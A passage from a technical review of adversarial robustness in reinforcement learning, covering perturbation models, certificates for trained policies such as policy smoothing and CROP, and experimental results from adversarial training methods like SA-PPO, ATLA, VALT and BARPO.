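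For a camera, ε usually limits how much each pixel can change. Suppose the limit is 5 of 255 brightness levels. Dimming the lights by 10% changes a pixel of brightness 200 by 20 levels, and shifting the camera by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a shelf from black to white. Both changes exceed the limit, although a person would hardly notice the second.

### What smoothness can and can't do

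A false observation does harm only through the action it triggers. If a deterministic policy's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, an observation error of ε changes its action by at most L × ε. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) builds networks with such a limit for tasks with discrete actions. For an example with continuous commands, suppose the robot slows down near a shelf and its command falls by 2 units per metre, from 1 at half a metre to 0 at the shelf. With ε = 0.1 metres, a false reading changes the command by at most 0.2. If the adversary of Nie and colleagues has a limit of 0.2, it can make any such change, so for this policy a guarantee against that adversary also covers the sensor errors.

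The SA-MDP adversary can't always imitate a change in the motor. Two metres from the shelf, the policy commands 1 for every reading within the permitted error of 0.1 metres. A motor at 80% strength delivers 0.8, which none of those readings would trigger. Making the policy smoother doesn't strengthen the motor, and it further limits the actions the adversary can trigger. A policy whose commands change sharply with the reading might let the adversary imitate the weak motor, but whether it can depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues recommend robust MDPs for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length.

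A smooth policy doesn't protect against every sensor error either. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) separates the weakness of an unsmooth policy from a weakness that comes from the environment. Its example is an agent that has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. Suppose the agent is a robot, the narrow bridge leaves 5 centimetres on either side of it, and its position sensor can be off by 10. However smoothly the robot steers, it can drive off the edge while its sensor shows it in the middle. It has to plan for the error and choose the wide bridge.

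### Changes that the developer has listed

An adversary that generates environments can imitate any deployment condition that its parameters can express, but no others. It can imitate new shelf positions if shelf positions are among its parameters. The maze generator of Dennis and colleagues can place at most 50 blocks, so it can't produce a maze that needs 60. If the real building is one of the levels the adversary could generate, the agent's return there is at least the best possible return minus the agent's worst-case regret.

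Developers can also add parameters for the physics. A motor-strength parameter covers a motor that is weak in either direction, without the lopsided limit of the NR-MDP, and a side-wind parameter covers the gust that no rotor command could imitate. But if mass ranges from 80% to 120% of normal, a robot that is 25% heavier is outside the set. A single friction value for the whole building doesn't cover one wet aisle, and if the adversary sets motor strength only once per episode, it can't imitate a motor that fails halfway through.

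Dao and Fern raise a similar objection to domain randomization, which usually randomizes only physical parameters and holds them fixed from step to step. Real motors can have friction, torque limits or delays that depend on the current state, which no fixed parameter value can reproduce. Parameters that change at every step could come closer, but the developer still has to decide what they affect.

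### Ten shifts compared

In the table, "no" means that a shift fails the test in general, although it may pass for a particular policy or task. The entries for action errors assume a deterministic, memoryless policy. A new goal changes the reward for the same state and action, which neither an action adversary nor an observation adversary can do. Chen and colleagues classify delay separately from observation and action errors because no single component of an MDP represents it cleanly.

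| Deployment shift | NR-MDP | PR-MDP | SA-MDP | Generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | If the resulting action error is in range | If it changes the action with probability at most α at every step | Up to ε | If noise is a parameter |
| Sensor bias | If the resulting action error is in range | No | Up to ε | If bias is a parameter |
| Delay | If the late action is in range | No | If the state moves at most ε meanwhile | If delay is a parameter |
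| Weak actuator | Down to 1 − 2α of full strength | No | No | If strength is a parameter |
| Push | If matched and in range | If rare, one step long and like an available action | No | If forces are parameters |
| Mass | Heavier only, if thrust is the only force | No | No | If mass is a parameter |
| Friction | If matched, but not in full braking | Only rare slips that resemble an available action | No | If friction is a parameter |
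| Layout | No | No | No | Within the generator's limits |
| Goal | No | No | Only errors up to ε in its observed position | If the goal is a parameter |
| Appearance | If the resulting action error is in range | No | Only changes up to ε per pixel | If appearance is a parameter |

If a shift fails the test, the guarantee no longer holds, but training may still help. The earlier robot prepared for takeovers on 10% of steps and chose the inland route over the cliff route. If the true rate is 20%, the shift is outside the set and the robot earns only 5.2 on average, but the cliff route, which an ordinary agent would have taken, would earn −11.6. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes use action disturbances to stand in for changes in the dynamics that don't come from the actions. Only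 experiments can show how well this substitution works.

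## Certificates for trained policies

The proofs in the earlier sections describe ideal solutions, but a developer needs to know how a particular trained network will perform under attack. Most certificates in reinforcement learning cover false observations and give one of two guarantees. An action certificate guarantees that no permitted false observation changes the agent's action in a given state. A return certificate guarantees that the episode's total return stays above a bound, even if some actions change.

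An action certificate doesn't show that the action is any good, since an agent that ignores its observations has one in every state.

### Proving that one action can't change

Many agents with a short list of actions use a Q-network, which takes an observation, estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. Certifying an action for a budget of ε means proving that its estimated value stays highest for every observation within ε of the true one. Since there are infinitely many such observations to test, convex relaxation replaces the network with simpler functions that bound it from above and below.

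A network alternates weighted sums, which are easy to bound, with a nonlinear step. The usual step is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output never rises above the straight line joining the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l)/(u − l).

Suppose the gap between the best action and the runner-up is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The true reading is x = 0, and the adversary can show the policy any x from −0.8 to 0.8. Bounding each ReLU separately by its largest value gives a gap of at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which doesn't rule out a change of action. Straight lines give tighter upper bounds, 0.4 + 0.5x for ReLU(x) and 0.4 − 0.5x for ReLU(−x). These sum to 0.8 for every x, so the gap is at least 0.2 and the action can't change.

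In a deep network the lines fit less well and the slack grows from layer to layer, so a certificate may fail only because the bound is loose. Developers can reduce the slack by using the relaxation during training, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020 with SA-DQN. They measured the action certification rate, which is the share of steps at which the action provably could not change if each pixel's brightness shifted by at most one level out of 255. The rate was 100% in the Atari games Pong and Freeway, about 98% in BankHeist and just under half in RoadRunner. An ordinary network scored zero in all four games.

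A second way to certify an action treats the network as a black box. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the Q-values over many copies of the observation, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The average can change only gradually with the reading. If q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best action and the runner-up, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the best action stays on top for every false reading within

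r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). With values of 0.7 and 0.5, r is 0.26σ. More noise raises the first factor but usually narrows the gap between the two values, so the best σ depends on the task.

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per step and a confidence level of 95%, so the two values have to differ by about 2.4% of the range before any certificate is possible. In Freeway, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the certified distance reached 1.6 for RadialRL, which trains on a worst-case loss, and more than 2 for SA-DQN. In Pong, the certified distance was low while the ball moved towards the opponent and highest as it approached the agent's own paddle, when the agent's move mattered most.

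### Why certified steps don't add up to a certified return

If every action in an episode has a certificate and the environment is deterministic, the episode and its return are the same with or without the attack. This argument fails if even one action lacks a certificate. Suppose a robot has certificates for 99 of its 100 steps, and at the remaining step the adversary can make it turn left instead of right. The robot then enters an aisle it never visited in the unattacked run, where no certificates have been computed, so the other 99 don't limit how much return it can lose there.

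Even a high certification rate can leave some steps in an episode uncertified. If each step independently had a 98% chance of being certified, only 13% of 100-step episodes would be certified at every step. Random transitions make this harder, because the certificates then have to cover every state the agent might reach.

When actions are continuous, a small change in the sensor reading nearly always changes the motor command slightly, so it is rarely possible to certify that the command stays exactly the same, even though the change may be harmless.

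CROP includes a search that computes a lower bound on the return from one given state in a deterministic environment. It finds which actions the adversary could trigger in that state, branches into each resulting state, and repeats the calculation. The lowest return over all branches is the bound, and it holds against an adversary that adapts. But with two possible actions at each step, the number of branches can double every step and reach about a million after 20 steps. The searches took from a few hours to five days. Wu and colleagues limited them to 200 steps in the Atari games and to 10 in CartPole (a pole-balancing task) and a highway-driving task.

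In Freeway, the search guaranteed RadialRL a score of at least 2 against a budget of 1.2 per step with σ = 0.75, but only 1 with σ = 1. In Pong, it gave useful bounds only for small budgets. Each state's certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence in the whole search as 0.95^N, where N is the number of states that the adversary can exploit. This confidence is 60% for 10 states and under 1% for 100. Setting the confidence at each state high enough to cover 1,000 states together would fix this, and would raise the required gap only from 2.4% to about 4.5% of the range.

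### Certifying the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. The agent adds Gaussian noise of size σ to each observation and acts on the result. The adversary has one budget B for the entire episode and may divide it as it likes:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where δ_t is the change to the observation at step t. If the return reaches some level c with probability p when nobody attacks, it does so under any such attack with probability at least

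Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With B = σ the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.28), or about 0.61, and with B = 2σ it is about 0.24.

| Probability without attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

A developer estimates p by running the noisy agent many times. Repeating the calculation for every level c gives a lower bound on the whole distribution of returns, and so on its mean. If the unattacked returns are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the certified mean works out as

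m − s × B/σ.

At B = 2σ, an agent that averages 100 has a certified mean of 80 if its spread is 10, but only 40 if its spread is 30.

The total budget B is harder to interpret than the ε of an SA-MDP. Spread evenly over 400 steps, B = 0.2 allows a change of 0.2/√400 = 0.01 per step, but the adversary could instead use all 0.2 on one crucial reading. A range sensor that can be off by 0.1 metres on each of 100 steps needs B = 0.1 × √100 = 1 metre. To keep B/σ at 1, the robot must then add noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre to every reading, which is ten times the largest error the sensor can make.

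### Adversaries that adapt during the episode

Policy smoothing adapts a method from image classification, where the attacker changes a single image before the classifier adds noise. The noisy versions of the original and altered images then have normal distributions with the same shape but different centres, and the certificate follows from how much these distributions overlap.

The proof for images fails for an episode because the adversary sees the agent's action before it chooses the next false reading, and that action reveals something about the noise. If the noise makes a shelf look close and the robot brakes, for example, the adversary can save its budget for a moment when the robot drives on. The second false reading then depends on the noise in the first reading, so the attacked sequence of readings no longer follows the shifted normal distribution that the proof assumes.

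Kumar and colleagues replace it with a proof in three steps:

1. For any adversary that randomizes, there is a deterministic one that does at least as much damage.
2. Given what has happened so far, the bound depends only on the combined size of the remaining changes, not on their direction or timing. One can therefore move the last change into the step before it, and repeat this until the whole budget sits on one number in the first observation.
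3. That leaves two normal distributions on a line, with centres a distance B apart. The worst event of probability p is that the noise in this number stays below a threshold, and a shift of B lowers its probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An adversary therefore can't push an agent below this bound by adapting, though in a real task its best attack may still involve waiting for a crucial moment. The bound is the best possible one based on p, B and σ alone, because the adversary achieves it in a one-step game that pays out exactly when the noisy reading is below a threshold.

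The same theorem fills a gap in CROP. Besides its search, CROP has a global bound on the return, computed from 10,000 noisy episodes. For a budget of ε per step over H steps, it bounds the p-th percentile of the attacked return by a lower percentile of the unattacked return,

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

When ε√H = σ, the attacked median is at least the unattacked 16th percentile. Wu and colleagues also bound the mean, but at the same budget that bound subtracts 80% of the range of returns, and they call it too loose for practical use. Their proof assumes that the attacker fixes all its changes in advance, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover an adaptive attacker. But an attack of ε per step has a total size of at most ε√H, so setting B = ε√H in the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile without that assumption.

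### Where policy smoothing works and where it fails

Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise on four tasks: CartPole, Mountain Car, 250 steps of Freeway, and a one-point game of Pong that takes about 100 steps. They certified each agent's return from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. In CartPole and the short Pong game, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent got under attack. The attacks they tried on smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow for, and they could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

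The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The certificate has to allow for tasks in which one false reading ruins everything that follows, but in Pong the agent loses only a point or so before play restarts. An attacker needs √21, or about 4.6, times the budget to attack 21 points as strongly as one point. Certifying the agent against that budget takes 4.6 times the noise, but the agent can't tolerate more noise in a longer game.

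### Other budgets and attacks on actions

In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) extend return certificates to other kinds of attack. They run the noisy agent without an attack and record its returns. They consider every reweighting of these episodes whose divergence from the original (a measure of how far two distributions differ) stays within a limit determined by the attacker's budget. The certificate is the lowest average return among these reweightings, which they find by convex optimization over two numbers. They chose those numbers using 1,000 episodes and computed the final bound from 10,000 more, at 99% confidence.

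For the total budget B of policy smoothing, they report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway. This gain can't come from a tighter worst-case bound, because no valid method that uses only the unattacked returns, B and σ can guarantee more than policy smoothing does. For any distribution of unattacked returns, there is a one-step game in which the return falls steadily as the noise in one reading rises. Shifting that reading by B lowers the probability of reaching each return threshold to the policy-smoothing bound, for all thresholds at once.

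If both calculations are valid, their results must differ because they allow differently for the limited number of episodes, and that allowance can be large. If all 10,000 test episodes succeed, the general-purpose inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for most returns gives p ≥ 0.984 at 99% confidence, which certifies a success rate of 55% at B = 2σ. An exact binomial calculation gives p ≥ 0.9995, which certifies 91%.

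Mu and colleagues also certify against attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). When that sum is at most σ, their method guarantees that an average return between 0 and 1 falls by no more than 0.38. Policy smoothing already covers this attack, because the square root of the summed squares is never larger than the sum of the absolute changes. Its guarantee is at least as strong. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, policy smoothing guarantees a success rate of 0.61, compared with 0.52 for Mu and colleagues' method.

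Their certificate for attacks on actions is a more substantial addition. The budget is the number of chosen actions that the adversary may change in an episode, and the agent protects itself by sometimes deliberately taking an action other than the one it chose. Suppose the agent has two actions and swaps its choice for the other one on 20% of steps, after the adversary has made any change. Changing one choice then makes any given sequence of actions at most 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely. A failure rate of 5% can therefore rise to at most 20% after one change and 80% after two. This simple argument gives no guarantee for three changes.

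Mu and colleagues use a finer bound and show certified returns for CartPole, where more frequent swaps improved robustness to attack. The budget is still small compared with that of a PR-MDP, where α = 0.05 means an average of ten takeovers in 200 steps.

### Training for a better certificate

Training with noise makes a policy tolerate noise, but it doesn't directly optimize the certificate. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) add a term to the training loss that widens the gap between the two highest Q-values, since a wider gap makes an action harder to change. Applying this term directly made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they train a second network in the ordinary way on noisy observations, and train the main network to imitate the second network's choices while widening the gap.

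They certified the agents with policy smoothing on CartPole, highway driving, one-point Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. CAMP's largest gain over training on noise alone came in a version of CartPole where the agent sees its last five observations. With σ = 0.4, it doubled the certified return there for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did clearly better in highway driving. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 29.8 GPU hours instead of 14.6 in Freeway.

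The Atari games had smaller gains and smaller budgets. In Freeway, the gains were most noticeable at budgets between 0.15 and 0.4, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame by one brightness level has a size of 84/255, or about 0.33. SA-DQN's action certificates cover that change in every frame, whereas here it uses up most of the budget for the whole episode.

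Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with noise training and with NoisyNet, which randomizes the network's weights, but not with SA-DQN or RadialRL. Those two methods had the strongest certificates in most of CROP's Atari tests, so it remains open whether CAMP improves on them.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a different quantity. A mean return of 9 can hide a 10% chance of getting nothing, which may matter more than the mean. In this September 2026 paper they use the exponential utility

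(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0,

which penalizes variable returns, more strongly the further β is below zero. For a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the utility at β = −0.5 is 4.5. At B = σ the chance of success may fall to 0.61, which takes the mean down to 6.1 and the utility to 1.9.

Li and colleagues adapt the method of Mu and colleagues and test it on CartPole, a lunar-landing task and a machine-replacement problem. Risk-averse training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for large budgets, even when the bound was on the plain mean. Too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. This may be because a larger budget B puts more weight on the spread of returns s in the formula m − s × B/σ, so reducing the spread can raise the bound even if the mean m falls somewhat, but not if it falls too far.

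The landing task used budgets of up to 1 and noise of 0.05. At that noise level, the certified value for a 90% success rate is only 4% at a budget of 0.15, so the bounds guarantee little over most of the range.

The proof by Li and colleagues also assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation. This is harmless for the two budgets in their experiments, because Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst case has this form. But Li and colleagues state the method for every ℓp norm with finite p, and for p above 2 an attacker can gain by spreading its changes over several observations. Under an ℓ4 budget, which limits the fourth root of the summed fourth powers, an attack spread over 400 observations of one number each is 4.5 times as large in the ℓ2 sense as one concentrated on the first. Certificates for such budgets would need a different proof.

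### What the noise costs

Smoothing can lower an agent's return even when nobody attacks, because the agent acts on noisier observations. In CROP's Freeway tests, the natural return of ordinary agents fell rapidly as the noise level σ grew, and their best σ was around 0.1. SA-DQN and RadialRL kept their natural return with σ as high as 4. In Pong, nearly all methods needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. Wang and colleagues likewise describe a noisy agent's certified return as significantly lower than its return without noise.

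CROP computes its action certificates by averaging over many noisy copies of each observation, which is slow. Evaluating 10,000 copies took between 2 and 9 seconds per step, far too long for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Policy smoothing draws noise only once per step.

All these certificates assume that the dynamics stay the same. The probability p comes from runs in one environment, usually a simulator, and the proofs compare those runs with attacked runs in the same environment. If the real robot is heavier than the simulated one, its success rate without an attack may be 0.7 instead of 0.9, and a certificate computed from 0.9 is no longer valid. Measuring p on the real robot would avoid this, but 10,000 five-minute episodes would take about 35 days of continuous running.

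### Guarantees over sampled environments

Environment generation guarantees robustness to changed layouts and physics only if training reaches an equilibrium, which no theorem ensures for neural networks. A certificate applies to the trained network itself, even if training stopped early. For new environments, the closest equivalent to a certificate is a statistical test of the finished policy on randomly drawn levels.

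Suppose a developer tests a robot in 1,000 random warehouses and scores each episode from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.80, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, gives 95% confidence that the mean over all such warehouses is at least 0.76. If the robot is deterministic and succeeds in each of 300 random warehouses, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of them overall. Neither calculation depends on how the robot was trained or how many parameters its network has.

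Both need three assumptions:

- The developer draws the test levels independently.
- The levels met in deployment come from the same distribution.
- The developer didn't use the test levels to train or choose the policy. Picking the best of 20 policies on the same 1,000 levels widens the margin in the first example from 0.04 to 0.055.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.05, the guaranteed mean falls from 0.76 to 0.71. If deployment consists entirely of warehouses from the rare 1%, there is no guarantee, whereas minimax regret would still limit the regret there. In mazes, where a program can compute the shortest route, a developer can also measure regret on sampled levels. These measurements bound how often regret is high, but not how high it is on the worst level.

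The policy smoothing certificate can cover the random choice of level, because its proof allows any random process for generating states. Each test episode can then take place in a new warehouse, and p is the success rate over both warehouses and noise. With p = 0.90 and B = σ, the certified 61% holds even if the adversary knows the layout and tailors its false readings to it, but not if the adversary can also choose the warehouse.

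## Experiments with attacked observations

Certificates exist for only some trained agents, so most of the evidence on defences against false observations comes from experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers train an agent, freeze its policy and try several attacks on it in its training environment. At every step, the attacker may change each number in the observation by at most ε. The researchers report the natural return, which is the average return without an attack, and the attacked return, which is the lowest average return under any of the attacks tried.

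No attack can push a policy's expected return below its worst case, so apart from sampling error, the return measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst case. A certificate gives a lower bound. If one agent has a return of 2,000 under attack and another has 1,000, a stronger attack could still reverse their ranking.

Most of these experiments use robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. An observation has 11 numbers in Hopper and 111 in Ant. The usual attack budgets, applied to normalized observations, are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The reward is mostly for moving forward, so an attacker who makes a robot walk backwards can make its return negative.

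### Penalizing sensitivity to false readings

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested the training penalty that their bound on lost value had suggested. They added it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy draws its motor commands from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, and the penalty is

½ Σ over visited states s of ( max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) ).

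For one motor, each term is half the square of the largest shift in the average command, measured in standard deviations. If a false reading can shift the command by up to 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the term is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. An ordinary gradient search for the most damaging ŝ never moves if it starts at the true reading, because the shift and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or computed an upper bound by convex relaxation.

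The resulting method is called SA-PPO. SA-DDPG applies a similar penalty to DDPG, which trains deterministic policies, and SA-DQN penalizes a Q-network when a false observation could change its highest-valued action. The table shows results for whichever version of the penalty had the higher return under attack.

| Task and algorithm | Ordinary: natural | Ordinary: attacked | With penalty: natural | With penalty: attacked |
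|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Pong, changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 turned a perfect win into a total defeat for the ordinary agent. The penalized agent's score of 21 is certified, so no stronger attack within that budget can lower it. The MuJoCo scores are not certified. In Hopper, random errors of the same size as the attacks did little harm to ordinary PPO, which still earned 2,915. A developer who expects only small random sensor noise may therefore need the penalty less than one who expects worst-case errors.

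### Why training on attacked observations failed at first

Zhang and colleagues also tried the more obvious defence of attacking the agent while it learns, with poor results. In Hopper, the natural return was 174 when they attacked half of the training steps and 6 when they attacked every step. The Walker2d and Humanoid agents did no better. In Pong, attacking half of the frames lowered the natural return to 10 and left the attacked return at −21.

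One reason is that the PPO agents trained against an attack with the wrong objective. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so the attacker looked for the false observation with the lowest estimated value. That observation looks like a bad situation, but the action it triggers may be harmless in the robot's real situation. For example, a false observation of a shelf just ahead would only make a robot brake.

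Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training again in their 2021 paper. This time the Hopper agent had a natural return of 2,755, so the earlier collapse was not inevitable. However, its return under attack was only 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO. They argue that the attacks used in training were too weak to prepare an agent for stronger ones.

### Training the attacker and the agent in turn

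The best attack on a fixed policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP, so an attacker can search for it with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that takes the true state as input and outputs a change to the observation, which is then clipped to the budget. The network's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. This attack requires no access to the agent's network, and because it is trained to lower the return of the whole episode, it can change observations in ways that cause a fall several steps later.

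The learned attacker lowered returns more than earlier attacks had. In Ant, it reduced the ordinary PPO agent's return to −872, compared with 268 under the strongest earlier attack. SA-PPO's return fell from 3,412 to 2,511 in Ant and from 3,668 to 2,908 in Walker2d, but SA-PPO still did much better than ordinary PPO.

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains the agent against the same attacker. The two take turns learning, with the other's network held fixed. Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, because memory can help an agent recognize false observations. The table shows returns under attack, each from the agent with median robustness out of 21.

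| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Memory did little for agents that had never trained against an attacker, but it improved ATLA in every task. Without memory, ATLA did worse than the penalty alone in all four tasks. It did especially badly in Ant, where the attacker has to learn to change 111 numbers at once. The comparison doesn't include an agent with memory and the penalty but no attacker, so it can't show how much the attacker contributed to the result in the last row.

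### Cheaper estimates of the worst case

Alternating training roughly doubles the number of steps in the environment, and two later methods tried to make worst-case training more efficient. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, an attacker that learns which action to push the agent towards. A separate calculation then finds the false observation that pushes the policy towards that action. In Ant, the attacker chooses 8 numbers instead of 111. PA-ATLA is alternating training with this attacker.

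WocaR-RL, from 2022, has no attacker. It trains a second value network on the target

r + γ × min over reachable a of Q_worst(s′, a),

where the reachable actions are those that some permitted false observation could trigger in s′. Convex relaxation supplies an estimate of this set. The policy then learns to favour actions whose worst-case value is high. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, WocaR-RL needed 2 million steps in HalfCheetah, compared with 10 million for ATLA.

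### Training without a separate attacker

Nakanishi and colleagues introduced virtual alternative training (VALT) in 2025. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and needs fewer new environment steps than PPO. Alternating training works poorly with such algorithms because the attacker learns from episodes of a fixed agent, but the agent keeps changing.

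VALT gets the attacker's values from the agent's own network. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s if attacks continue afterwards. Showing ŝ in state s is then worth

−Σ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a,

to the attacker, so there is no need to learn its values separately. VALT also softens the attacker by charging it for departing from uniformly random errors. In one version, the attacker shows ŝ with a probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/λ), where V(s, ŝ) is the agent's value when it sees ŝ. Suppose there are two permitted readings, worth 10 and 8 to the agent. With λ = 1 the attacker shows the worse one 88% of the time, and with λ = 10 only 55%. As λ approaches 0, it becomes the worst-case attacker of the SA-MDP. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes random errors with the worst observation that a gradient search can find.

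These are the results for HalfCheetah, where each agent faced eight attacks:

| Method | Steps (millions) | Natural return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 10,985 | −51 |
| SAC with penalty | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 |
| SAC with a trained attacker and penalty | 6 | 7,487 | 1,823 |
| ATLA with penalty | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 |
| VALT-EPS with penalty | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 |

VALT-EPS was more robust than SAC, but its natural return was 45% lower. Training against a learned attacker took six times as many steps and produced a less robust agent. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that two separately trained players rarely reach a Nash equilibrium, and that a softer attacker makes learning more stable.

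The results in the other tasks were less favourable to VALT. In Hopper, ordinary SAC was already robust, with a return of 2,979 under attack, and VALT-EPS reached 3,212. In Walker2d, the penalty alone did slightly better than either version of VALT. In Ant, the better version of VALT had a return of 2,757 under attack, compared with 3,196 for PPO with the penalty.

That last comparison is uneven, however. SAC agents have an action-value network, and an attack that used it was often the most damaging. PPO agents have no such network, so they faced a weaker substitute. Without the action-value attack, VALT-EPS's return under attack in HalfCheetah would have been 5,216 instead of 4,647.

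Random noise can also be harmful in Ant. Uniformly random errors within the budget reduced ordinary SAC's score from 6,583 to 996, while the softened version of VALT still scored 6,552.

### Why robust training can settle for low returns

As explained earlier, when an attacker can't change which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust one. Even so, training against attacks usually lowers the policy's return. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) attribute this loss to how gradient training searches for a policy.

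Gradient training stops at a stationary policy, where no small change to the parameters improves the objective. Against the strongest attacker, the objective is the attacked return, which is close to the natural return for robust policies and far below it for fragile ones. If every path of small changes from a low-return robust policy to a high-return one leads through fragile policies, training has to lower the attacked return before raising it, and may never reach the better policy. In a task with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a stationary policy with a low value.

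The proposed remedy, BARPO, mixes ordinary training with training against a different attacker, which maximizes the change in the agent's action probabilities regardless of the return. Each table cell gives the natural return followed by the attacked return.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
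| Strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Strongest attacker and ordinary training | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Mixing in ordinary training is enough to restore the natural return, so the attacked returns are better evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation. Training against the strongest attacker directly optimizes the attacked return, so if it found the best policy, no other method could do better on that measure. Yet BARPO without ordinary training beat this method's attacked return by 4% in Hopper, 173% in Walker2d, 209% in HalfCheetah and 61% in Ant, so training against the strongest attacker must have missed the best policy. This fits the account of valleys, but the training attacker also only approximates the strongest one,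 and the tests can't separate the two causes.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker according to what the agent can still achieve. They give the example of a narrow bridge. In open space, an attacker can hide nearly everything from the agent, and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, and if there is no other way to the goal, the agent learns nothing.

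They choose a share c between 0 and 1 and allow an attack only if an agent that has adapted to it could still secure

Q_worst(s, a) + c × [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)],

where Q_normal is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest attack. If these are 10 and 0 and c = 0.3, the attack has to leave at least 3 within reach. This rules out unwinnable situations, much as a regret-maximizing generator avoids the sealed loading bay.

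The share c also determines how cautious the agent becomes. If the values are close to these limits, the agent switches to a safer action when the reward it gains under the worst attack exceeds c/(1 − c) times the reward it loses without an attack. For example, the robot's cliff route yields a reward of 10 without an attack, and its inland route yields 6. With c = 0.3, the robot goes inland if that route is better by more than 1.7 under the worst attack. With c = 0.7, the difference has to exceed 9.3. If the strongest attack would remove all reward everywhere, the inland route has no advantage under attack and the robot stays on the cliff route, though it may still learn to recover from errors there.

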